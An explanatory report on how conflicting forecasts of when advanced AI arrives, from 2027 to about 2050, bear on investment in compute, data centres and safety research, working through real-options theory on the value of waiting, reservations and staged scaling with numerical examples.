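# How conflicting AI timeline forecasts affect investment in compute and safety

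## How far apart are the forecasts, and which spending depends on them?

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. Some forecasters name a single year, while others assign probabilities across many years. Most forecasts are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work, though nearly every forecaster defines it a little differently. At the end of 2026, the prominent forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century.

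Companies and funders have to commit money long before anyone can tell which forecast was right. A data centre due to open in 2029 needs land, a grid connection and a builder in 2026 or 2027. A research group that hopes for results in 2030 has to start hiring at about the same time.

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind buy or rent compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Hyperscalers, which run very large cloud data centres and include Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, build much of that capacity and rent part of it out. Banks and bond investors lend against it, and chip makers and power companies expand their plants to supply it. Philanthropic funders such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, pay for safety work, meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Governments pay for regulators,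 research institutes and some compute of their own.

Their purchases vary widely in how long they take to arrive and how long they last. The ranges below are round figures for typical cases, and individual projects often fall outside them.

| What the money buys | From commitment to use | Useful life |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | a few months to a year or more | about 4–6 years |
| Data-centre building | about 1.5–3 years | 20–40 years |
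| Gas-fired power plant | about 3–7 years | 30–40 years |
| Nuclear power plant | 10 years or more | about 60 years |
| Safety research programme | 1–2 years to hire and start, often 3–5 more for mature results | as long as its methods fit current AI systems |

A single project therefore involves several bets over different periods. Chips installed at the end of 2026 will be worn out or outdated by about 2031, so whether they pay off depends on the next five years. The building and its power plant could still be standing in 2050.

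### The forecasts at the end of 2026

The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group that became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within about two years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, a company would rather keep such an AI and lose all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028.

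A report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, influenced them most. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes one main piece of evidence, a plot of the test scores of every model Anthropic has built, including three internal ones better than any the public has seen. The line becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI's own help with the research accounts for about 80% of it. Lifland and colleagues convert this into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a figure that high by November 2026 was below 4% in even their most aggressive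 model.

They then extrapolated in several ways. The simplest method extends recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, in a straight line. It reaches the milestone in July or September 2027. An exponential extrapolation of workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks give late 2027. The group's full simulation, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of the acceleration, gives a median of February 2027.

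The four dates fall within about a year and a half of each other, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because the methods share inputs, many of which come from Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check the most important part of Anthropic's input, which the company redacted as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. If METR's estimate is wrong, several of these dates will move together.

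The late end of the range comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of several hundred AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers. LEAP also surveys superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate prediction. Its definition of AGI is demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert named 2050 in the April and May 2026 wave.

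The 2050 median assumes that most of the panel will agree, some time before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. On the same assumption, the chance is 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the year of even odds is in the later 2050s. These results are approximate because each published figure is itself a median across panellists. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement, but their median year was slightly earlier, 2047. The panel answered half a year before METR's report came out, and some members may since have changed their minds.

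Most company leaders' forecasts are near the early end of the range. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) collects several statements from early 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AGI within a few years, possibly by 2027, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI expected human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months. Elon Musk predicted AGI for the end of 2026, after earlier predicting it for 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has called superintelligence "in sight".

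Statements like these are hard to plan around because most of them lack a probability and a test that would settle them. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds that some of the company's wording ("we expect") implies a probability above 50%, while other statements read differently. The speakers also raise money on the strength of their forecasts, which is a reason for suspicion, though their record is better than that suggests.

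The forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, falls in between. Its question on general AI had a central estimate of September 2032 from about 1,800 forecasters, according to a copy that Longterm Wiki saved on 15 March 2026. An older reading of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of July 2032, with the middle half of the probability running from November 2027 to December 2041. The question is about a single unified system that meets a list of criteria. One criterion, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces, is reliably passing a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose the system as a machine.

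Some people who follow the evidence closely doubt that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance at under 50%, "but not so far under", and worries that others are overreacting to one report. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and disputes the time horizon, METR's measure of the longest task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter pieces of real work than the charts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released figures in comparable detail. So METR's evidence comes from one company and Naam's from two others. METR also measured progress on well-specified tests, which Naam thinks make AI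 look more capable than it is, so both could be right about what they measured.

### Why forecasters disagree

Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the forecasts are for different milestones. The 2027 date is for a superhuman AI researcher, which has to excel at only one job inside one company, at whatever price that company will pay. The 2050 date is for AGI as LEAP defines it, which must be able to do every desk job, be available to buy, and cost no more than five times a person's wage.

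But different definitions explain only part of the gap between forecasts. The AI Futures Project gives roughly even odds of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, while LEAP's experts give about a one-in-five chance of something fairly close to it by 2039. A price cap and a commercial launch requirement might account for a few years of that difference, but the rest exists because the forecasters disagree about what will happen.

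Much of the disagreement is about whether AI that can do AI research will create a feedback loop, with each model helping to build a better one. If it does, the step from a superhuman researcher to AI that can do all white-collar work might take months. The AI Futures Project builds this loop into its model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which introduces an earlier LEAP wave, says that "some experts" believe in the resulting explosion of capabilities. A forecaster who doubts the loop can accept every benchmark result to date and still expect decades of ordinary progress.

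Even people who share a model can make very different forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) gives separate forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Eli Lifland for an "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance by January 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Halstead also gave 10% by January 2027, but did not reach 90% until January 2050. Lifland gave 10% by June 2027 and 90% by October 2070. Their 10% dates were within five months of each other, while their 90% dates spanned about forty years. In an exchange about such differences on the AI Futures Project's blog, one author attributed some of them to particular parameters and the largest of the rest to "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents leads.

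*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which covers the first three LEAP waves and 339 experts, attributes about half of the total variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. This split applies to all the questions in those waves together, so it may not hold for the date of AGI alone. If it does, and if variation means variance, a planner who learned which expert to trust would cut the variance by half but the standard deviation by only about 30% (the square root of one half is 0.71), because the typical expert is unsure too.

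Forecasters also disagree about how quickly the economy will take up new technology. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They asked how fast AI would progress by 2030, and what would happen to the economy under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Most of the experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than about how fast AI would progress. An investor who knew whether such AI would arrive in 2027 or 2050 would therefore still not know when an investment in it would pay off.

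### A forecast that moves by years within months

The AI Futures Project has documented its forecast revisions unusually carefully, so it is a good case for studying how revisions affect a plan. *AI 2027* described the year its authors then thought most likely, the mode of their distributions. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) points out that several newspapers later overstated the change by comparing the old mode with a new median. The medians did move, first to later dates and then to earlier ones. In the table below, "AGI" means top-expert-dominating AI.

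| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

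In November 2026 both men moved to 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, a milestone for which Lifland's median had been about 2030.

The forecasters revised their dates during 2025 because they had corrected errors in their first model and Kokotajlo judged that events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes its revision to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task he thought an automated coder would need to handle from three years to one. Over a longer period, both forecasts have moved much earlier. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

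Why such large swings? The arithmetic of exponential growth accounts for a good part of them. The August update includes a model with three inputs: the factor *u* by which AI currently speeds up coding, the number of months *d* in which *u* − 1 doubles, and the speed-up at which the automated coder arrives, which Kokotajlo set at 20. The remaining time in months is then

*d* × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)).

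With his estimates, *u* = 2 and *d* = 5, the answer is 21 months, or May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives November 2027. The present speed-up is just as uncertain. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because developers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 times. Keeping *d* at 5, a present speed-up of 1.04 puts the date in spring 2030 and a speed-up of 4 puts it in September 2027. A new measurement can move even a careful forecast of this kind by two years.

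Forecasts that shift this quickly are hard to use when planning a data centre. A developer who broke ground in April 2025 based on Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI would have seen it move from 2028 to the end of 2030 within nine months, then move earlier again within two years of breaking ground. A developer who cancelled and restarted construction as the median moved would have paid twice and finished late.

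A more useful question to put to a forecaster is how likely the milestone is within the life of the asset. Take chips that will serve until the end of 2031. On the August figures Kokotajlo gave the automated coder more than a 90% chance of arriving in that time, and Lifland somewhere between 50% and 90%. LEAP's experts gave their own, harder milestone less than 20%. For a power plant that runs until 2065 the same comparison is roughly 60% for LEAP against 90% or more for Kokotajlo, so the forecasts disagree most about the assets that wear out soonest. (This says nothing about what the plant earns while it waits.)

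*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* states that the AI Futures dates also assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Regulation, a voluntary pause or a war over chip supply would delay the milestone. An investor has to add such delays before using the dates, while someone preparing for the worst case may prefer the dates unadjusted.

Given the same uncertainty, Mowshowitz writes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. The philosopher Toby Ord likewise argues for planning across a wide range of dates. To divide a budget between the two cases, a funder still needs to estimate how likely each one is.

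### How recent forecasts scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had expected. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. A reader who expected what they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have been about right.

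Todd includes his own missed forecasts. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem of the Millennium Prize class. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. LEAP's experts expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. AI had nearly reached that level by 8 May, when METR measured 3.1 hours, before LEAP's survey had closed.

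These misses should shift someone who expects 2050 somewhat towards 2027, but less than the length of the list suggests. The questions are correlated, since one unexpectedly good year for AI makes dozens of forecasts too slow at once. Most of the questions also concern benchmarks and revenue over a year or two. The forecasts that Todd checked about GDP and employment, where most people expected no large effect yet, proved accurate.

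In an earlier exercise, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored predictions that 421 people made at the start of 2025 about how the year would go. Their median forecast was close on most benchmarks. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath and 88% on a test of software repair, and the actual scores were 40.7% and 80.9%. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later, partly because someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still doubt that benchmarks measure what matters.

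The largest error in that survey was the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, which was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* projected annualised revenue of $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

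### Capability dates and revenue dates

These revenue figures show why an investor needs to distinguish the capability date, when an AI system can first do a given kind of work, from the revenue date, when customers pay enough for that work to support the investment. Amodei uses the same distinction when he explains how much compute Anthropic can safely buy.

Revenue can lag far behind capability. Customers have to test a system, rebuild their procedures around it and sometimes wait for regulators. Karger and colleagues note that even the most powerful technologies can take decades to reshape an economy. The experts they surveyed expected annual US GDP growth to rise only to around 4% by 2050 if the rapid scenario came true by 2030. GDP is an imperfect guide to AI companies' income, because they could take a growing share of spending even in a slowly growing economy. Still, the forecast suggests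 that AI better than people at most tasks would not by itself fill every data centre immediately.

AI companies can also earn revenue before AGI arrives. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release, when Kokotajlo and Lifland both placed AGI years away. A hyperscaler could therefore profit from chips bought in 2026 even if LEAP is right about 2050, as long as customers keep buying less capable systems. A superhuman AI researcher could also appear in 2027 and earn nothing directly, if its owner kept it in-house and gave it compute that would otherwise have served customers.

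Forecasters sometimes use revenue projections to estimate when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) started from frontier AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion, growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. If that trend continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, close to the size of the present world economy, around the end of 2031. Growth by a factor of 3 a year would move that point to about 2033, and a factor of 2 would move it to 2038. The AI Futures Project gives the method some weight as evidence about AGI, but concedes that nobody knows what level of revenue would mark it. The growth rate matters more to a lender than the $100 trillion date, because it determines whether borrowers can repay their loans long before then.

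Different funders depend on different dates. Lenders, power companies and hyperscalers depend on the revenue date because they recover their money from customers. AI developers depend on both the capability date and the revenue date, since a lead in capability may be valuable before it earns anything, but they have to pay suppliers in the meantime. Safety funders and governments depend on the date by which a safeguard has to work, which may come before the public sees the system. Anthropic, for example, has set a threshold of AI letting it make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. METR's central estimate for October 2026 was already about two years of progress in one.

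## When does uncertainty about dates make it better to wait?

An investor who cannot tell whether advanced AI will arrive in 2027 or 2050 can build a data centre now, give up on it, or wait a year to see how AI develops and then decide. Economists worked out much of the logic of that choice in the 1980s, with factories, canals and power stations in mind. The logic is easiest to follow for an investor with no rivals, because nobody else can take the customers in the meantime.

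Waiting is better only if it brings useful information and the investment is irreversible, meaning that the investor could not recover all the money after a change of mind. McDonald and Siegel (1982) note in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that an investor who was certain of recovering the cost would gain nothing by waiting.

Spending on compute is partly irreversible. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a steel plant, which only another steel company would buy. If the owner wants to sell because demand for steel has fallen, other steel companies will not pay much for the plant. Computers have many possible users, but even new ones resell for well below their purchase price. AI chips have both problems to some degree. If advanced AI comes late, many of the companies that could use a large cluster will have spare chips of their own.

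### Why a profitable project can be worth delaying

Business schools teach that a company should invest if the expected income, discounted to today's money, is at least as large as the cost. Pindyck uses an imaginary widget factory to show how this rule can fail. The factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there.

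At a discount rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected gain of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected gain of $386 in today's money. The extra $86 is the option value of waiting. Building at once would be better if the factory cost less than $642, or if the chance of the higher price were above 88%.

Bernanke (1980, published 1983) states the general rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. An investor should commit now only if waiting would cost more than the probability that news in the next period will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake.

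The size of the possible good news does not affect the rule. In the widget example, suppose the higher price were $200 instead of $150. Building now would gain $550 and waiting $636, so waiting would still be $86 better. If the lower price were $30 instead of $50, the advantage of waiting would grow from $86 to $186. Economists call this the bad news principle. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that the investor collects the profits that follow good news under either plan, so they cancel out. The choice then depends on how the income an early builder earns before the good news comes compares with the saving from paying the construction cost later or never.

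Maoz concludes that a regulation reducing only very high profits does not change when a firm invests, as long as the firm would already have invested at a lower level of profit. By the same logic, a windfall tax on hugely successful AI companies need not delay a lone investor's data centre, even though it makes the data centre less valuable.

The principle holds only if a company that builds late can still collect the full payoff from a good outcome. If waiting a year means losing part of the income from an early arrival of advanced AI, that lost income is a cost of waiting, and a larger payoff can then be a reason to build sooner.

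Bernanke also argues that uncertainty gives a reason to wait only if it will soon shrink. He represents an investor's beliefs as an urn of white and black marbles. The share of white marbles is the estimated chance of success, and each new observation adds a marble. If the urn holds five of each colour, one more white marble raises the estimate from 50% to about 55%. If it holds fifty of each, the estimate rises only to about 50.5%. Both investors start with the same odds, but the one with ten marbles has more to learn in the next year and so has more reason to wait. A funder torn between 2027 and 2050 should therefore ask how much the coming year is likely to change the odds, as well as what the odds are now.

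### The threshold for investing

In the widget example all the uncertainty disappears after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, the published version of their paper, solve the harder case in which a project's value keeps fluctuating. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the result standard in their 1994 textbook *Investment under Uncertainty*. The investor should build once the project's value reaches a threshold *T*:

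*T* = *I* × β / (β − 1)

Here *I* is the cost of the project, which the investor cannot recover. The number β is always above 1, and it is the percentage by which the option to invest gains value when the project's value rises by 1%. It depends on three quantities:

β = ½ − (*r* − δ)/σ² + √( [(*r* − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2*r*/σ² )

The risk-free interest rate is *r*. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage changes in the project's value. Finally, δ is the yearly cost of waiting, such as the income the finished project would have earned, as a share of the project's value.

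In Pindyck's base case, *r* and δ are 4% and σ is 20%. Then β is 2, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. The table below applies the formula to other values, with the interest rate still at 4%.

| Volatility (σ) | Yearly cost of waiting (δ) | Value needed for each $1 of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | $2.00 |
| 30% | 4% | $2.76 |
| 50% | 4% | $4.92 |
| 20% | 8% | $1.39 |
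| 50% | 30% | $1.46 |

More volatility raises the threshold, and a higher cost of waiting lowers it. The last row is probably the most relevant to AI compute, whose value is very uncertain but may also fall quickly. If each year of delay loses about 30% of the project's value, the investor should build once the project is worth $1.46 per dollar of cost. With the same volatility, the threshold would be nearly $5 if waiting cost little. McDonald and Siegel find the same pattern. With a volatility of about 14% and an interest rate of 2%, their threshold is twice the cost if the project's value has no trend, but only 1.04 times the cost if the value shrinks by 25% a year.

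The formula fits AI imperfectly. It describes a value that moves up and down gradually, whereas a new model or a single report can change expectations about AI in a day. McDonald and Siegel allow for one kind of jump, in which a competing invention suddenly makes the project worthless. A higher chance of such a jump lowers the threshold, because the opportunity may be gone before the investor uses it. The discount rate is also partly a matter of judgement. There is no agreed way to choose it unless a traded asset moves closely with the project's value, and no traded asset closely tracks the arrival of AGI.

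### An example with compute

A two-outcome example suits the AI case better. Suppose a block of compute costs 100, and advanced AI is equally likely to come early or late. The compute will be worth 250 if AI comes early and 40 if it comes late, because the owner will then have to rent the chips out for ordinary work. Building now has an expected net value of 145 − 100 = 45.

Now suppose that the investor can learn which case holds by waiting a year, but that the delay cuts the payoff in the early case from 250 to 200. After waiting, the investor builds only in the early case, for a gain of 100. At even odds and a 10% discount rate, waiting is worth 45.5 today, slightly more than the 45 expected from building now. In Bernanke's terms, waiting avoids a loss of 60 in the late case, worth 30 at even odds, but gives up 59.1 in the early case (150 today minus the 90.9 that 100 in a year is worth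 today), or 29.5 at even odds.

The investor may also be able to buy a reservation, such as an option on land with a grid connection and a place in the chip maker's queue. If the reservation costs 10 and keeps the early payoff at 230, it is worth half of 130, discounted, minus 10. That comes to 49.1, which is more than either building now or waiting without a reservation. If the reservation costs more than 13.6, waiting without one is better.

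The ranking is fragile, as these variations show.

| | Base case | Late case worth 70 | Bankruptcy costs 30 in late case | News only 80% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 45 | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Wait a year | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 30.9 |
| Reserve, then decide | 49.1 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 31.8 |

In the second column, the chips have a better fallback use, which raises the value of building now to 60 and makes it the best choice. The value of waiting doesn't change, because the investor still would not pay 100 for chips worth 70. A hyperscaler with many other customers for its servers is in roughly this position. The third column describes a borrower whose company would fail if AI came late, losing 30 to legal costs, forced sales and broken contracts. This lowers the value of building now to 30, so two companies with identical forecasts can be right to act differently.

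The last column assumes that the news the investor gets after a year points to the true case only 80% of the time. Waiting is then worth 30.9 and the reservation 31.8, so the investor should build at once. The news has to be right about 95% of the time before the reservation matches building now. Some forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which suggests that a single year's news about AI is less reliable than that.

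The best choice also depends on the odds of the early case. With the original payoffs and fully reliable news, it is best to wait if those odds are below 37%, to reserve if they are between 37% and 54%, and to build if they are higher. If "early" means within the life of chips installed at the end of 2026, an investor who applied the LEAP experts' odds for AGI (under 20%) would wait, while one who applied Kokotajlo's odds for an automated coder (over 90%) would build. Lifland's range of 50% to 90% is mostly above the threshold for building. These milestones differ, and none is a revenue date, so the comparison shows only how far apart sensible decisions can be.

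### What weakens the case for waiting

In the example, the investor can open for business as soon as the news arrives. But with a three-year lead time, someone who waited until 2029 for proof of demand would open in 2032. In a 1996 model by Bar-Ilan and Strange, a firm that has started building can serve customers if times turn out to be good, and can limit its losses by abandoning the project if they turn out to be bad. A firm that has not started misses the good years. Greater uncertainty can make those missed years more valuable, so it can be a reason to start sooner.

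In *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, Maoz (2008) modified an earlier model so that he could solve it exactly. If the construction lag is short, uncertainty always discourages investment. If the lag is long enough, moderate uncertainty encourages investment and only high uncertainty discourages it. The longer the lag, the wider the range over which uncertainty encourages investment. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that uncertainty makes no difference to when or how much to build if the lag exceeds a certain length and the investor does not discount the future. Real investors do discount the future, often at 10% or more, so this limiting case is not a guide to their decisions.

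Other models of long construction reach the opposite conclusion. In *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, Majd and Pindyck (1987) consider a firm that can adjust its spending as construction proceeds. They find that this flexibility magnifies the discouraging effect of uncertainty. The result depends on what the investor can do halfway through. Developers build large AI campuses in phases and can postpone the next hall, as in Majd and Pindyck's model. They have fewer chances to pause work on a grid connection or a power plant, and delaying the order means going without electricity for years.

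The effect of a lag also depends on whether the investor knows the probabilities. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, considers a project that pays out once, after a delay. Under Knightian uncertainty, the investor does not know the right probabilities and plans for the worst of several possible trends. With growth of 10% a year, a discount rate of 20% and volatility of 20%, her formula gives a threshold of 2.35 times the cost if there is no delay. A five-year delay lowers it to 1.42, because the payoff is expected to grow during the delay. But if the worst trend the investor takes seriously is a fall of 20% a year, the threshold with the same delay rises to 2.97. AI forecasters disagree about the probabilities themselves, so a cautious lender may have good reason to wait before funding a long build, even when a confident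 developer would hurry to start it.

Another objection is that an investor cannot learn some things just by waiting. Murto points out that investors in the standard theory learn by watching, and he adds a type of uncertainty that passive waiting does not resolve. Pindyck makes a similar distinction in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, using nuclear power plants in the 1980s as his example. A firm will learn the price of labour and materials whether or not it builds, but it learns how much work the plant needs only as it builds.

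Much of what an AI investor wants to know is of this second sort, because someone has to train a model with ten times the compute to find out what it can do. In the compute example, suppose a year of waiting revealed nothing. Starting late would then have an expected value of 120 − 100 = 20, or 18.2 in today's money, far below the 45 from building now. If a small first stage cost 20 and revealed the answer, with another 80 due a year later only in the early case and the early payoff still 230, it would be worth 48.2, more than building everything now.

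Another reason to build is that profits may rise more when prices are high than they fall when prices are low. Suppose an hour of computing costs $1 to supply. At a steady price of $1.50, the owner earns $0.50 an hour. If the price is equally likely to be $0.50 or $2.50, the average price is the same, but the owner can switch the chips off at the low price and earn $1.50 an hour at the high one. The average profit is then $0.75 an hour, so the unpredictable price makes the chips more valuable.

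The evidence for this effect outside AI is weak. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) tested the main theories on a panel of US manufacturing firms. It found that uncertainty lowered investment, as the theory of irreversible investment predicts, and found no sign of a boost from profits of this shape. Late twentieth-century factories may be a poor guide to AI, where a few very good outcomes could account for most of the expected return. But an investor who relies on those outcomes needs to show that the extra profit would go to the owner of the chips rather than to the chip maker, the power company or the customer.

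### Two models of AI investment

Epoch AI has built uncertainty about automation into a simulation of the whole economy called the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or *GATE* (2025). More compute and better algorithms let AI automate more tasks, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more compute. An imaginary planner divides the economy's resources between consumption, compute, research and other capital to make people as well off as possible over time. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute each further step of automation will take. Epoch AI reports that the best plan in the model is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, a result it calls dubious.

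In an optional version, the planner doesn't know which of several curves correctly relates the compute used to train the largest AI model to the share of tasks that AI can do. The curves are identical at first. Then the false ones flatten out at some share below 100%, while the true one continues to full automation. Suppose the planner gives a 50% chance that progress will stall at 40% of tasks, a 25% chance that it will stall at 70%, and a 25% chance that it will not stall. Once a model trained with more compute can do more than 40% of tasks, the planner rules out the first possibility and raises the probability of each of the others to 50%.

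Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce or delay investment, partly because the planner is risk-averse, but *GATE* gives no figure for the size of the reduction. It is also hard to tell how much of any reduction comes from uncertainty itself. The basic version takes full automation for granted, and the optional one adds only worse possibilities, so the planner's expected return falls as well as becoming less certain. The planner can rule out a false curve only by training a larger model, so it would learn nothing by waiting a year. *GATE* therefore supports the claim that doubts about AI reduce the best level of spending, but not the claim that an investor should pause in order to learn.

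Companies that buy AI services also have to decide when to commit. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a limited pilot or wait. Full deployment earns money at once but ties the firm to a design that may capture only a fraction of later improvements in AI. A pilot earns nothing directly but teaches the firm how to use AI well. After a year, the firm sees how far AI has advanced and, if it has not yet deployed fully, decides whether to do so.

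Whether a firm should wait depends largely on how much of the later improvement in AI its system can capture. In one of Tewari's examples, AI is expected to become 80% more capable. If an early system captures only 20% of that improvement, full deployment is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117, in arbitrary units. If the system captures 80%, because the firm can easily swap in a new AI model, full deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. Faster expected progress can also make it better to postpone full deployment. When AI is expected to reach 2.4 times today's capability, fully deploying the system that captures 20% is worth 0.016, and the pilot is worth 0.726.

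If progress becomes more uncertain but its average stays the same, waiting and piloting both become more valuable, while the value of deploying immediately doesn't change. A pilot is still worth running only if the expected gain from what the firm learns exceeds the pilot's cost, so a demonstration that yields no reusable lessons isn't worth running.

Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, and he chose his numbers to illustrate the model, not to match real companies. He does cite one study, by Gandhi and colleagues (2026), which found that investment fell after a popular AI assistant launched in late 2022 at firms whose staff did more work that generative AI might affect. Gandhi and colleagues interpret this as a response to uncertainty.

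Under Tewari's model, faster AI progress could delay a data centre owner's revenue, because customers might run small pilots while they wait for better AI and postpone the large contracts that were supposed to pay for the building. So far, this has not stopped AI revenue from beating forecasts. One plausible reason is that many customers use AI through software that lets them switch AI models cheaply, which favours early deployment in Tewari's model.

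### Scaling in steps

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors would respond to uncertainty by increasing compute in steps. A thousandfold increase at once would be ruinous if the returns disappointed. Even the second phase of Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. It is safer to increase compute tenfold, sell the resulting AI products and see what they earn before deciding whether to increase it tenfold again. To show how investors react to a proposal for one huge increase, Epoch AI cites the disbelief that met OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman when he tried to raise $7 trillion for chips and infrastructure in early 2024.

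Larger steps in compute investment take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent up to about $30 million of compute almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion of chips in about half a year. Spending $3 billion requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, the company also needs a large power plant, which takes two to three years. Investing $300 billion would require a new chip factory, which takes four to five years. Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year to the wait before investors can see what the previous increase earned.

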